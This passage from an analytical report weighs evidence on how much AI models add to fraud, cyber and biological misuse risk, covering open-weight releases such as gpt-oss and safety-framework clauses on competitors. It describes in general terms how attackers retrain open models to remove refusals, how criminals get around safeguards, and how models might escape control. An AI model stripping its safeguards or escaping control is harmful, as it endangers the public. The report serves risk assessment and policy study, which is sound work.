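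The second figure is less reassuring than the first. Nearly a third of responses scored three or more, and a three means the model organised information more efficiently than manual research would. A fraudster who saves time could make more attempts, even if no single attempt is more convincing.

The web search baseline is also weaker than it sounds, because nobody searched the web for comparison. UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the study, equates the risk from most responses with the risk from a basic internet search. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline rests on experts' intuition about what a search would find. A trial with a control group that had only a search engine would have tested that intuition.

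The average also depends on the mix of models and requests. A fraudster who gets a refusal can change the wording, and requests with an innocent pretext scored 0.86 points higher on actionability and 1.20 points higher on information access. The fraudster can also choose a more compliant model. Two of the 14 models were "uncensored" open-weight models, which other developers had retrained to remove their safeguards. These two models scored four or more on actionability, the level at which material is ready to use, in 22.5% of their responses, compared with 5.6% for all 14 models. One of the two, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, had the highest predicted actionability score of any model when requests had an innocent pretext.

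UK AISI says that the most helpful responses came almost entirely from open-weight models with weak or missing safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's figures. The study tested about 30 configurations, and the two uncensored models had one each. If every configuration ran equally often, these two models produced only about a quarter of the responses that scored four or more on actionability, and less than a tenth of the responses that scored four or more on information access.

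The study covered only text, although much of the reported fraud involving AI uses synthetic images or video. It also measured the help that models offer, which is a less direct measure of harm than a trial's success rate, because a ready-to-use message may fool nobody and a generic one may fool a victim who is lonely or in a hurry.

### From a success rate to a total

Attackers differ in number, skill and choice of victim, so the product that Anterola and colleagues use for expected harm needs a separate calculation for each group of attackers. With *N*ᵢ attempts a year by group *i*, a success rate of *p*ᵢ and an average harm per success of *h*ᵢ, total harm is

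*H* = Σ (*N*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ).

A trial estimates the change in *p*ᵢ for one group, on a task that stands in for a real attack. The formula's other terms have to come from other sources, and they can easily matter more than the trial's result. Suppose novices make 1,000 attempts a year and cause $1,000 of damage per success, while skilled criminals make 100 attempts and cause $100,000 per success. If AI raised novices' real success rate by 18 percentage points and skilled criminals' by 5, matching the gains in the RAND trial, skilled criminals would cause an extra $500,000 of damage and novices only an extra $180,000, even though the novices' success rate rose more.

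Multiplying the trial's gain by the current number of attempts and the average harm works only if the number of attempts stays constant, other attackers and defenders don't respond, and the gain doesn't depend on how many people use the model. These are the three assumptions from the biofuel dispute, applied to misuse.

These assumptions fail in the invented example from the start. Its 14.8 successes without the release correspond to an average success rate of 1.48%.

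| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Change due to the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 1,000 | 1.48% | 14.8 | |
| Release, and nothing else changes | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | +5.2 |
| Release also attracts 200 more attempts | 1,200 | 2% | 24 | +9.2 |
| Victims also become warier | 1,200 | 1.5% | 18 | +3.2 |
| Defenders also improve their systems | 1,200 | 1% | 12 | −2.8 |

A trial cannot detect the 4 successes from the 200 new attempts, because the researchers decide how many people attempt the task. The onboarding effect in the RAND trial hints that real attempts might rise, since people who would have given up early may keep going.

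Defenders might then use the new model to find and repair weak points before attackers reach them. If this cuts the success rate to 1%, total successes fall to 12, below the 14.8 without the release. A trial on an undefended test system would still show that the model doubles an attacker's chances. Sperisen and colleagues note that their own test covers only attacks, so it leaves out any help AI may be giving defenders. They recommend tests in which people actively defend the target, though these cost much more and the results depend on the defenders' skill.

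The better defences should be credited to the release only if it caused them. Suppose defenders would have made the same improvements anyway, halving every success rate. There would then have been 7.4 successful attacks without the release, so the 12 with it would be an increase of 4.6. Successful attacks fall from 14.8 to 12 in either case, so the trend doesn't reveal the release's effect, just as the unchanged corn area didn't reveal the effect of the ethanol mandate. A formula that counts only successful attacks also omits the money defenders spend, which is another cost of the attacks.

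Each attacker's gain can rise or fall as more attackers use AI. If many fraudsters send convincing messages, people learn to distrust such messages, and each fraudster does worse than the first one did. In the table, this reduces the effect to 3.2 extra successes, even though attempts have risen by a fifth. Attackers can also make one another's work easier. In RAND's second test, one AI model found what an earlier model had left behind on the target and used it to save time and money. If a real system had not been fully cleaned up after an attack, the second attacker would have a better chance than the first.

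### Modelling nine kinds of attack

The most detailed attempt to estimate every term in the formula is the cyber risk model that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025. It covers nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to governments stealing defence secrets. For each one, the model estimates the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes per year, the probability of success and the damage in dollars per success.

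The researchers began with a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI, or get nothing useful from it. They took the figures from police and government reports, security companies, news coverage and case studies, mostly from the previous two or three years, and had an expert review each scenario. These data are poor because attackers seldom disclose their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

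To estimate the probability of success, they broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and assumed that the attacker must succeed at every step. The probability of the whole attack is then the product

*P* = *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₙ,

in which each factor is the chance of completing a step after completing the previous ones. Suppose an attack has four steps with a 60% chance of success at each. The whole attack succeeds 13% of the time. If AI raises the chance at every step to 70%, the attack succeeds 24% of the time, but if AI improves only one step, the figure rises to just 15%. Small gains throughout an attack can therefore matter more than a larger gain at a single point, unless that point is where most attackers fail.

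To connect these quantities to something measurable about AI, Murray and colleagues chose two benchmarks as risk indicators. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers asked experts to estimate each quantity if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

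Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each gave a best guess, a range and a level of confidence, discussed the reasons with the others, and then estimated again. One scenario required up to 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, and the process took weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

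They then linked the quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a range of possible values that depends on the quantities feeding into it. A computer repeatedly drew random values from these ranges, using one expert's estimates at a time, and multiplied them to get the annual damage. The resulting distribution of possible losses reflects each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among the experts.

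In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. Expected damage fell for espionage by governments and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools could mislead capable attackers or slow them down, but part of the fall is a side effect of the method. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrow ranges around the typical cost of an attack, which left out rare disasters. Suppose nine attacks in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $21 million, for an average of $3 million. An estimate that AI raises the typical cost to $1.5 million, with a narrow range around that figure, halves the average because it omits the rare disaster.

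In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of the number of attackers and other quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the model multiplies the estimates, so the increase in total damage predicted by the human experts could be more than ten times that predicted by the simulated ones. The model's least certain inputs are therefore the quantities that trials don't measure. Even among the human experts, estimates of quantities varied much more than estimates of probabilities.

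To find out which factors mattered most, the researchers divided each change among them using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors. Because the factors multiply, the rule uses logarithms here. If AI doubles the number of attackers and raises the success rate by half, total harm triples. The rule attributes log 2 ÷ log 3, or 63%, of the increase to the number of attackers and 37% to the success rate. This applies an attributional rule to a consequential total. No factor contributed the most in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker never did. The simulated experts thought that limited infrastructure and the fear of getting caught would keep the number of attempts down.

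The model doesn't include any new response by defenders, because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster. It also assumes that every attacker in a scenario has full use of AI with no effective safeguards. Both choices tend to raise the estimate. On the other hand, the model leaves out entirely new kinds of attack and may understate rare catastrophes. The nine scenarios also don't add up to the world's total cyber risk, which someone deciding whether to release an AI model would want to know.

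The baseline limits the model's use for that decision too. The model compares a world of attackers with AI to a world of attackers without it, so its estimate corresponds to the 10 extra attacks in the invented example, not the 5.2 caused by one release. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. AI has also become more capable since the estimates were made. The model predicts considerably more damage once AI can solve all the benchmark tasks, and by June 2026 Sperisen and colleagues thought AI was close to solving all security puzzles of this type.

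### What criminals write about AI

Researchers can check such estimates against what criminals say about their work in online forums. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive with more than 100 million posts from such forums and chat channels. They searched it for a list of AI-related terms and found 97,895 matching discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025. They sorted these by topic with software and analysed about 3,200 in detail.

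They found plenty of interest in AI but little sign that it had turned novices into capable hackers. Beginners mostly did better with ready-made scripts, which the forums already supplied. Experienced programmers used chatbots instead of search engines and reference sheets, often for lawful work. Several sellers advertised chatbots made for crime, but users rarely reported success with them, and the apparent developers of one admitted it was just an unrestricted version of an ordinary chatbot.

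AI made more difference in businesses that already relied on volume and automation, such as websites that exist to collect advertising revenue, networks of fake social media accounts, and romance scams. Even there, users described a lot of manual work to avoid detection by platforms. Hughes and colleagues argue that administration, customer management and getting the money out matter more to most cybercrime businesses than technical skill, which was never the main obstacle.

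This limits how far faster hacking can increase the number of attacks. Suppose technical work takes up a fifth of a criminal's time and AI makes it 2.2 times as fast, the estimate for novices in the RAND trial. The time needed for each attack falls by only 11%, so the criminal can make about 12% more attempts. AI that automated the administration could have a much larger effect.

The forums also contain evidence that gains do depend on the number of users. People who ran advertising websites complained that their income was falling, partly because Google's AI summaries kept readers from clicking through. They responded by using AI to produce more pages, which added to the glut. Romance scammers reported that some potential victims now talked to chatbots instead and that others had become suspicious of anything that looked automated. Some scammers went back to slower, more personal contact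 because it paid better.

Safeguards also seem to have had some effect. From late 2024, forum users complained that ways around them were hard to find and often worked for only a few days or a week. Uncensored models that people could run themselves were slower and less useful. Murray and colleagues assume that determined attackers can get past safeguards, and the forum posts are consistent with this, but delays and extra effort may still reduce the number of attempts.

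When Hughes and colleagues extended the study to July 2026, they found that forum users had adopted Claude for programming on a large scale from January, as legitimate software companies were doing. They still used it mainly for ordinary software, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. Many announced a finished project and then couldn't make money from it. Some users discussed AI agents, mostly for routine administration and running fake accounts. The researchers' main advice to governments and companies was "don't panic".

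The amount of discussion on forums, however, can be a misleading measure of how much criminals use a method. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues interpret as a sign of success, because people stop asking for advice once a method works. Yet they take the lack of discussion about AI in hacking as a sign that it isn't working, because a successful hacking method should first produce a burst of interest, followed by guides and services for sale, and they found neither. That argument is fairly good for open forums, but it doesn't apply to organised groups that work in private and have good reason to keep a profitable method to themselves.

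### Banned accounts and reported attacks

AI companies can observe some of the people who don't post on forums. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, but these accounts had the highest average risk scores. The score combines the user's apparent intent and skill, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

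Like other threat-intelligence reports, this one provides attributional evidence. It doesn't show whether the users would have managed without Claude, or how many victims they had. The increase could also come from the way Anthropic finds and selects accounts. Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from a larger set because these had enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. A selected sample of banned accounts also can't establish their claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing.

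Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, tried to measure the change in total harm by comparing reports of malicious activity before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They fitted a trend to the earlier weekly figures and tested whether later figures departed from it. On AbuseIPDB, a website where system administrators report the internet addresses that attacks come from, the number of reported addresses jumped by 1.12 million a week at the release, about a quarter above the earlier trend. Reports of cryptocurrency scams on Chainabuse, another website, jumped by 722 a week, or about three-quarters, and kept rising afterwards.

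The study has the right boundary for a question about total volume because it includes all reported activity, not just that of known AI users. Its weakness is the baseline, since other things may have changed around the same time. For example, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed less than three weeks earlier, which could have affected both the number of scams and people's readiness to report them. Luu and Samuel checked that Bitcoin price changes didn't explain the result, but they had no comparison series of crimes that AI couldn't have affected.

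The timing also gives reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused the jump. Criminals would have needed time to discover the chatbot and work it into their operations, so its effect should have built up over months. Instead, the number of reported addresses rose at once and then, if anything, fell slightly. That number is also a poor measure of successful attacks, since one attacker can use thousands of addresses and most attempts fail. The findings are compatible with a large effect of AI, but they would look much the same if reporting had increased for other reasons.

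Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and threat-intelligence teams build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. If the database linked banned accounts to confirmed attacks, researchers could estimate how many attempts succeed and what they cost victims. They would still need a comparison group, such as similar criminals who lost access to AI, to estimate how many of those attacks would have succeeded without AI.

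## Open-weight releases: whether existing AI models belong in the baseline

A company that runs a model on its own servers can ban a criminal's account. It can't do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters (weights) and run a private copy. Users can also retrain their copy not to refuse requests, as developers had done with the two uncensored models in UK AISI's fraud study. People often defend publishing weights by arguing that similar models are already available, so one more makes little difference, but this argument works only if existing AI models belong in the baseline.

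### Six steps for judging an open model

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, traced part of the dispute over open models to studies that covered different parts of the problem under different assumptions. They proposed six steps, adapted from computer security, for assessing any one type of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
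2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to that risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Suppose a study shows that an open model can write a convincing phishing email. Criminals already write such emails, and filters that block theirs may also block the model's. To establish marginal risk, the study would have to show that the model lets criminals send more emails, get more of them past the filters or fool more people.

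Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies, each on a different type of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six studies could not, on their own, show either that open models had increased the risk or that the risk was low, but Kapoor and colleagues stressed that this did not make the studies wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two types of misuse themselves and reached different conclusions. They rated the marginal risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images made of people without their consent. Open image models had made it much easier for non-experts to produce images of specific people, some of the models could run on a phone, and victims had already suffered harm.

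Later research has filled some of the gaps. The biology trials by Hong and Zhang and their colleagues had control groups, but they relied mainly on closed models, so they are better evidence about AI in general than about open weights. UK AISI's fraud study did include open-weight models, but it had no control group.

The low rating for software flaws most needs reassessment. It reflected the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without step-by-step human guidance, if it has the right tools and access. Astra is a closed model, but an open model with that ability would need a new assessment.

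The framework's creators also acknowledge that it can't settle a release decision, because it does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model or the drawbacks of withholding it. Some of those benefits concern safety. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a forum post, argues that published weights help researchers outside AI companies study a model's internal workings and retrain it for experiments. The post adds that the same access could speed up work on more capable AI, which might increase other risks.

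The framework also does not specify a single baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with web search, closed models, or a more restricted release of the same model. OpenAI used more than one comparison when it prepared its open-weight models.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accompanied two open-weight models released that August. As released, the larger model did not reach "High" capability in OpenAI's safety framework, the level at which the company requires stronger safeguards. Attackers could retrain it, though, so OpenAI also asked whether they could raise it to High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

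To answer them, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, built worst-case versions of the larger model. Simulating a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, they trained it to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible on biology or cybersecurity tasks. Developers of earlier open models had often reported only how reliably the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues drew a wider system boundary that included what other people might do to the model after its release.

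They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology, the worst-case version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the others. In cybersecurity, retraining barely helped, and every version scored below o3. Without hints, none of the models, including o3, could complete a simulated network attack. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the worst-case versions did not reach High.

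The comparison with open models was closer. Wallace and colleagues tested three of them, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, on four sets of biology questions. The worst-case version was generally the most capable, but it clearly led all three on only one set, and on the others at least one open model was level with it or only slightly behind. OpenAI decided this was not a significant advance and published the weights. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release may add a small amount of biological capability.

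OpenAI did not retrain the rival models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, since an attacker with the same budget could have improved the rivals too. Correcting for this bias would probably strengthen the case for OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio also ran its own tests, in which the worst-case version scored about as well as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access. Outside experts made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the experts had marked as most urgent.

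The baseline changed during OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss. OpenAI and SecureBio first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through, and OpenAI found that they were competitive with the worst-case version of gpt-oss in biology. If OpenAI had finished before those two releases, the same model would have looked like a larger advance.

### Equal scores can still mean added risk

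Similar test scores don't by themselves show that a release adds no harm. Suppose that in the invented example of 1,000 attacks, the new model is exactly as useful to attackers as the existing one, so that *p*₂ equals *p*₁. The formula for the effect of the release then shortens to

*N* × (1 − *s*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

If 60% of 1,000 attackers are able and willing to use the existing model, the release adds AI help only for the other 40%, who would otherwise have worked without it. If the success rate is 1.8% with either model and 1% without AI, the release causes 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.008 = 3.2 extra successful attacks. The effect falls to zero only if every attacker would have used the existing model.

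Test scores don't measure that share, which depends partly on hardware. According to the model card, the larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor and the smaller one can run with 16 gigabytes of memory. If a rival with similar scores needs much more hardware, some attackers could run gpt-oss but not the rival. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in how easy they are to run and retrain, but they considered only test scores. Leaving out these differences could make their comparison understate the true effect, whereas not retraining the rivals makes it overstate the effect.

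Access also complicates the comparison with o3. In biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals as a stand-in for what attackers could get by tricking the public version. A closed model belongs in a post-AI baseline only as far as attackers can get past its safeguards. If the safeguards stop half of the attackers, that half does not have o3 in practice, and an open model with lower scores could still help them. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of assuming a closed release is safe without examining how well its safeguards work.

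### The same decision under three measures

OpenAI uses a pre-AI baseline for its High threshold in biology and chemistry, but a post-AI baseline for its question about advancing open models. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists the thresholds used by members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021.

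| Measure | Comparison | Result for gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI baseline | Tools available in 2021 | Below High, judging mainly by test scores |
| Post-AI baseline | Open models available in August 2025 | A small addition in biology |
| Absolute risk | None | No estimate of total harm |

OpenAI inferred the pre-AI result by comparing the worst-case version's scores with those of o3 and with thresholds based on human experts. It did not compare novices who had gpt-oss with novices who had only 2021 tools. The trials of leading closed models from the same period had mixed results, since novices gained a lot on written tasks but showed no clear gain in the laboratory. So being below High does not mean that gpt-oss added nothing to what people could do in 2021.

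Test scores alone can't establish absolute risk, but Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider it alongside marginal risk. If developers consider only marginal risk, a series of open releases could raise the total risk to a dangerous level even though each release adds little.

OpenAI's decision was relatively easy because the pre-AI and post-AI comparisons supported the same conclusion. Suppose instead that another developer had already published a model that clearly reached High, and OpenAI had an equally capable one. A comparison with 2021 would show that OpenAI's model was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, which attackers could remove from an open-weight model. But the model would add little risk beyond the existing one, provided that most attackers could use either. Withholding it would therefore do little to reduce the total risk, even though that risk might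 be unacceptable.

### Fixed years and moving baselines

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes this as a choice between static historical standards and marginal risk assessments. A static standard measures every model against the same date, such as 2023, while the baseline for a marginal assessment moves because it includes whatever is already available.

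The argument for a moving baseline is that it describes what a company can change. Withholding gpt-oss would have denied everyone its benefits, perhaps with little gain in safety, because DeepSeek's model was already on people's computers. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a company might be unable to keep to a fixed standard if others ignored it, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

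But with a moving baseline, the least careful developer can affect everyone else's results. If one company publishes a dangerous model, every later model of similar ability appears to add little risk. The Forum also warns of "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Chen and Alaga, is mainly about the danger that each model can appear safe under a post-AI baseline while the combined risk from all models becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes too high. The last recommendation matters because even a clearly labelled post-AI figure would not show the total risk.

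In the original version of the invented example, where the second model raised the success rate from 1.8% to 2%, a post-AI assessment of that model measures only the increase of 0.2 percentage points. That is all the model added if all the attackers already use the first model, but the figure doesn't show that the success rate has doubled since before AI, which a pre-AI baseline would reveal.

Developers also have to decide whether their own earlier models belong in the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raised this question in 2024. If the same company made both models in the example, including the first in the baseline reduces the measured addition from 1 point to 0.2. The smaller figure may be right for deciding whether to release the second model, but it would be a poor measure of the company's contribution to the problem because it subtracts risk that the company created.

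A fixed baseline has practical difficulties too. OpenAI's biology threshold used 2021 tools, while Anthropic's used online resources from 2023, when ChatGPT was already public. A 2023 baseline could include help from early chatbots, which would lower the measured uplift, unless the company explicitly excluded them. In mid-2025, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compared their models with tools available at the time, and Microsoft specifically included open-weight models. The same model could therefore seem to add different amounts of risk depending on which company assessed it.

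Evidence about the world before AI also gets older every year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates risk without language models from historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, with help from experts. This works reasonably well while recent records still describe attacks made without AI. Later, analysts will have to estimate what crime would look like if AI had never spread. They will have to keep updating that estimate even though the baseline year is fixed, because software, defences and the number of criminals change for other reasons. Researchers studying ethanol had the same trouble estimating how much corn American farmers would have planted without the 2007 law.

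For biology, the Frontier Model Forum thinks a baseline year keeps the standard of comparison from shifting but may be too inflexible over a longer period. It considers the right baseline an open question.

### The case for absolute limits

Many established industries avoid some of these difficulties by deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* contrasts this with AI, where many developers report only the difference in risk from a baseline they chose. Under an absolute limit, a dangerous model would not become acceptable just because an equally dangerous one was already available.

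*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against marginal-risk reasoning with the example of a badly secured virus laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Most people would want the laboratory to improve its security or close, even if other laboratories were just as careless. Williams and colleagues note that biosecurity researchers do sometimes reason about marginal risk. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk. But such laboratories operate under much stricter regulatory oversight than AI developers.

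An example in the discussion under the post shows how small a marginal figure can look when total risk is very high. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. If one developer stops, the chance is still 1 − 0.2² = 96%. Each developer can therefore say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, although together they make a catastrophe almost certain. The three 3.2-point figures add up to less than a tenth of the 99.2% that would be removed if all three stopped, much as the five fish buyers' individual effects did not add up to the damage they caused together.

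The marginal figure is still correct for a developer deciding alone, but it is misleading for a government deciding whether to regulate all three. An absolute limit suits the government better, although it requires an estimate of total risk, and Williams and colleagues explain why such estimates are poor for rare catastrophes. It also requires a rule for what to do once the total exceeds the limit. A rule that blocks every new release could stop a model that adds almost no risk or mainly helps defenders, while leaving the dangerous models in circulation.

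### After the weights are public

Anyone who relies on a comparison made on the day of release assumes that its result will last. If it doesn't, a company can add safeguards to a closed model or withdraw access to it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that once weights are published, a developer can ask websites to stop distributing the model but can't recall existing copies. Governments face a similar limit. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

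Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone discovers, just after a release, how to use the model for one extra successful attack a month. If the company withdraws the model after two months, the expected addition is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 attacks. If the weights are public and the method works for three years, the expected addition is 0.1 × 36 = 3.6 attacks, or 18 times as many. This difference would not show up in a capability test, where the open and closed versions could score the same.

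The effect of an open release may also end while its weights are still available. If another developer independently publishes an equally useful model after six months, attackers could have used that one from then on, so the original release adds only 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 attacks. Competition between open models therefore gives companies a reason to regard the effects of their own releases as temporary. For example, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking caught up with the worst-case version of gpt-oss before OpenAI released gpt-oss.

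That reasoning holds only if the later model is independent of the earlier one. Developers can retrain open models, combine them or build products around them. Wallace and colleagues mention a research tool from the company Perplexity that appears to build on DeepSeek's R1 model. If an open release helps another developer produce a dangerous model sooner, including that later model in the baseline subtracts harm the first release helped cause. Tracing every contribution would be impractical, but a developer could at least ask whether its model would make the next one much easier to build.

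New methods can also improve a model after its release. Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do for several reasons, including their use of fairly simple software tools and limited training data. An attacker in 2027 could apply later techniques to the 2025 weights. An attacker with a better open model by then would have little reason to do this, though the old model may be cheaper or easier to run.

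Closed models have also become much more capable than those OpenAI used for comparison. In 2025, o3 was below High in both biology and cybersecurity. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested in April 2026, outscored every human expert on SecureBio's fixed sets of biology questions. By September, OpenAI had placed Astra at Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, published in October 2026, reports researchers' view that China's open-weight models are narrowing the country's capability gap with the United States. A developer that repeated OpenAI's comparison using the best current models as the baseline could report a small addition for a model much more capable than any OpenAI tested in 2025.

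Developers could reduce this problem by dating their comparisons and reporting the change since both a fixed year and the latest release. They could also estimate how long their model is likely to remain the most useful one to attackers. Repeating the tests later would help with decisions about the next model and warn defenders, but it could not reverse the release.

Safeguards that survive retraining would help more, though they are hard to build. OpenAI filtered dangerous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced, and found no clear effect from the halving. They expect that even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. They recommend research on models that resist retraining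 for particular harmful tasks, and more investment in society's defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks. Both would have to be ready before the first open model reaches High, because nobody could withdraw it afterwards.

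## Weaker safeguards at a competitor: when companies may lower their own

OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because open models of similar ability were already available. Some safety frameworks apply the same reasoning to safeguards. They allow a company to weaken its protections against misuse if a competitor offers an equally capable model with weaker ones, on the grounds that this adds little to the total risk.

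Williams and colleagues compared these clauses in October 2025 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation in London. Thirteen developers had published safety frameworks by then, and at least six of them took competitors' models into account.

| Company and date of framework | Role of competitors' models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent measures |
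| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer had a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It might adjust a model's security level if public models with weaker security had similar capabilities |
| Meta, February 2025 | It counted a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
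| Microsoft, February 2025 | It measured added capability relative to other available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It looked for material uplift beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would consider competitors when deciding how strongly to protect a dangerous model. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon would consider them earlier, when deciding whether a model is dangerous at all. Considering competitors earlier gives them more influence, because a model that isn't classed as dangerous doesn't trigger the safeguards.

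Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company also allowed itself to loosen them if any other developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

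The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has stricter conditions. To lower its safeguards, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that the other developer lacked comparable ones, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It would also have to keep its protection stronger than the other developer's and provide evidence of this.

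Anthropic replaced its clause with different commitments in February 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. By August the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Why a safeguard might be worth little

Suppose two models are equally good at helping with a cyberattack, but only one has safeguards. If every attacker can use the unprotected model, the other model's refusals don't stop any of them. The refusals may still deny help to researchers. In Mahato's test, two Claude models refused about a third of a set of legitimate biology questions. The engineers who maintain the safeguards could also be working on something that does reduce risk.

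Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a version of this argument. Google DeepMind made the related point that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. None of the frameworks mentions the commercial cost of being stricter than a competitor, but Williams and colleagues think it may be a concern too.

They also point out that this reasoning is unusual, since it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because another airline had killed more passengers. But the comparison is unfair to AI companies in the case of misuse, because an attacker can choose between models. How much one company's precautions protect the public therefore depends on the alternatives, whereas an airline's precautions protect its own passengers whatever other airlines do.

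The airline comparison works much better for accidents. If a chatbot's unsafe health advice seriously harms one user in 100,000, removing the safeguards from a second chatbot with 50 million users seriously harms 500 more people, however unsafe the first chatbot was. The risk of losing control of an AI system may also add up. If each of two carelessly built models has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, there is a 1.99% chance that at least one will. Williams and colleagues also warn that escaped models could make each other more dangerous.

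That leaves misuse. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold if lowering a safeguard is to leave the risk of misuse unchanged:

- Attackers know about the competitor's unprotected model.
- They can switch to it with little effort.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

They consider the conditions on awareness and switching questionable, and they think the condition on combined use is unlikely to hold. These ratings are judgements made without data on how attackers behave.

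### Do attackers switch?

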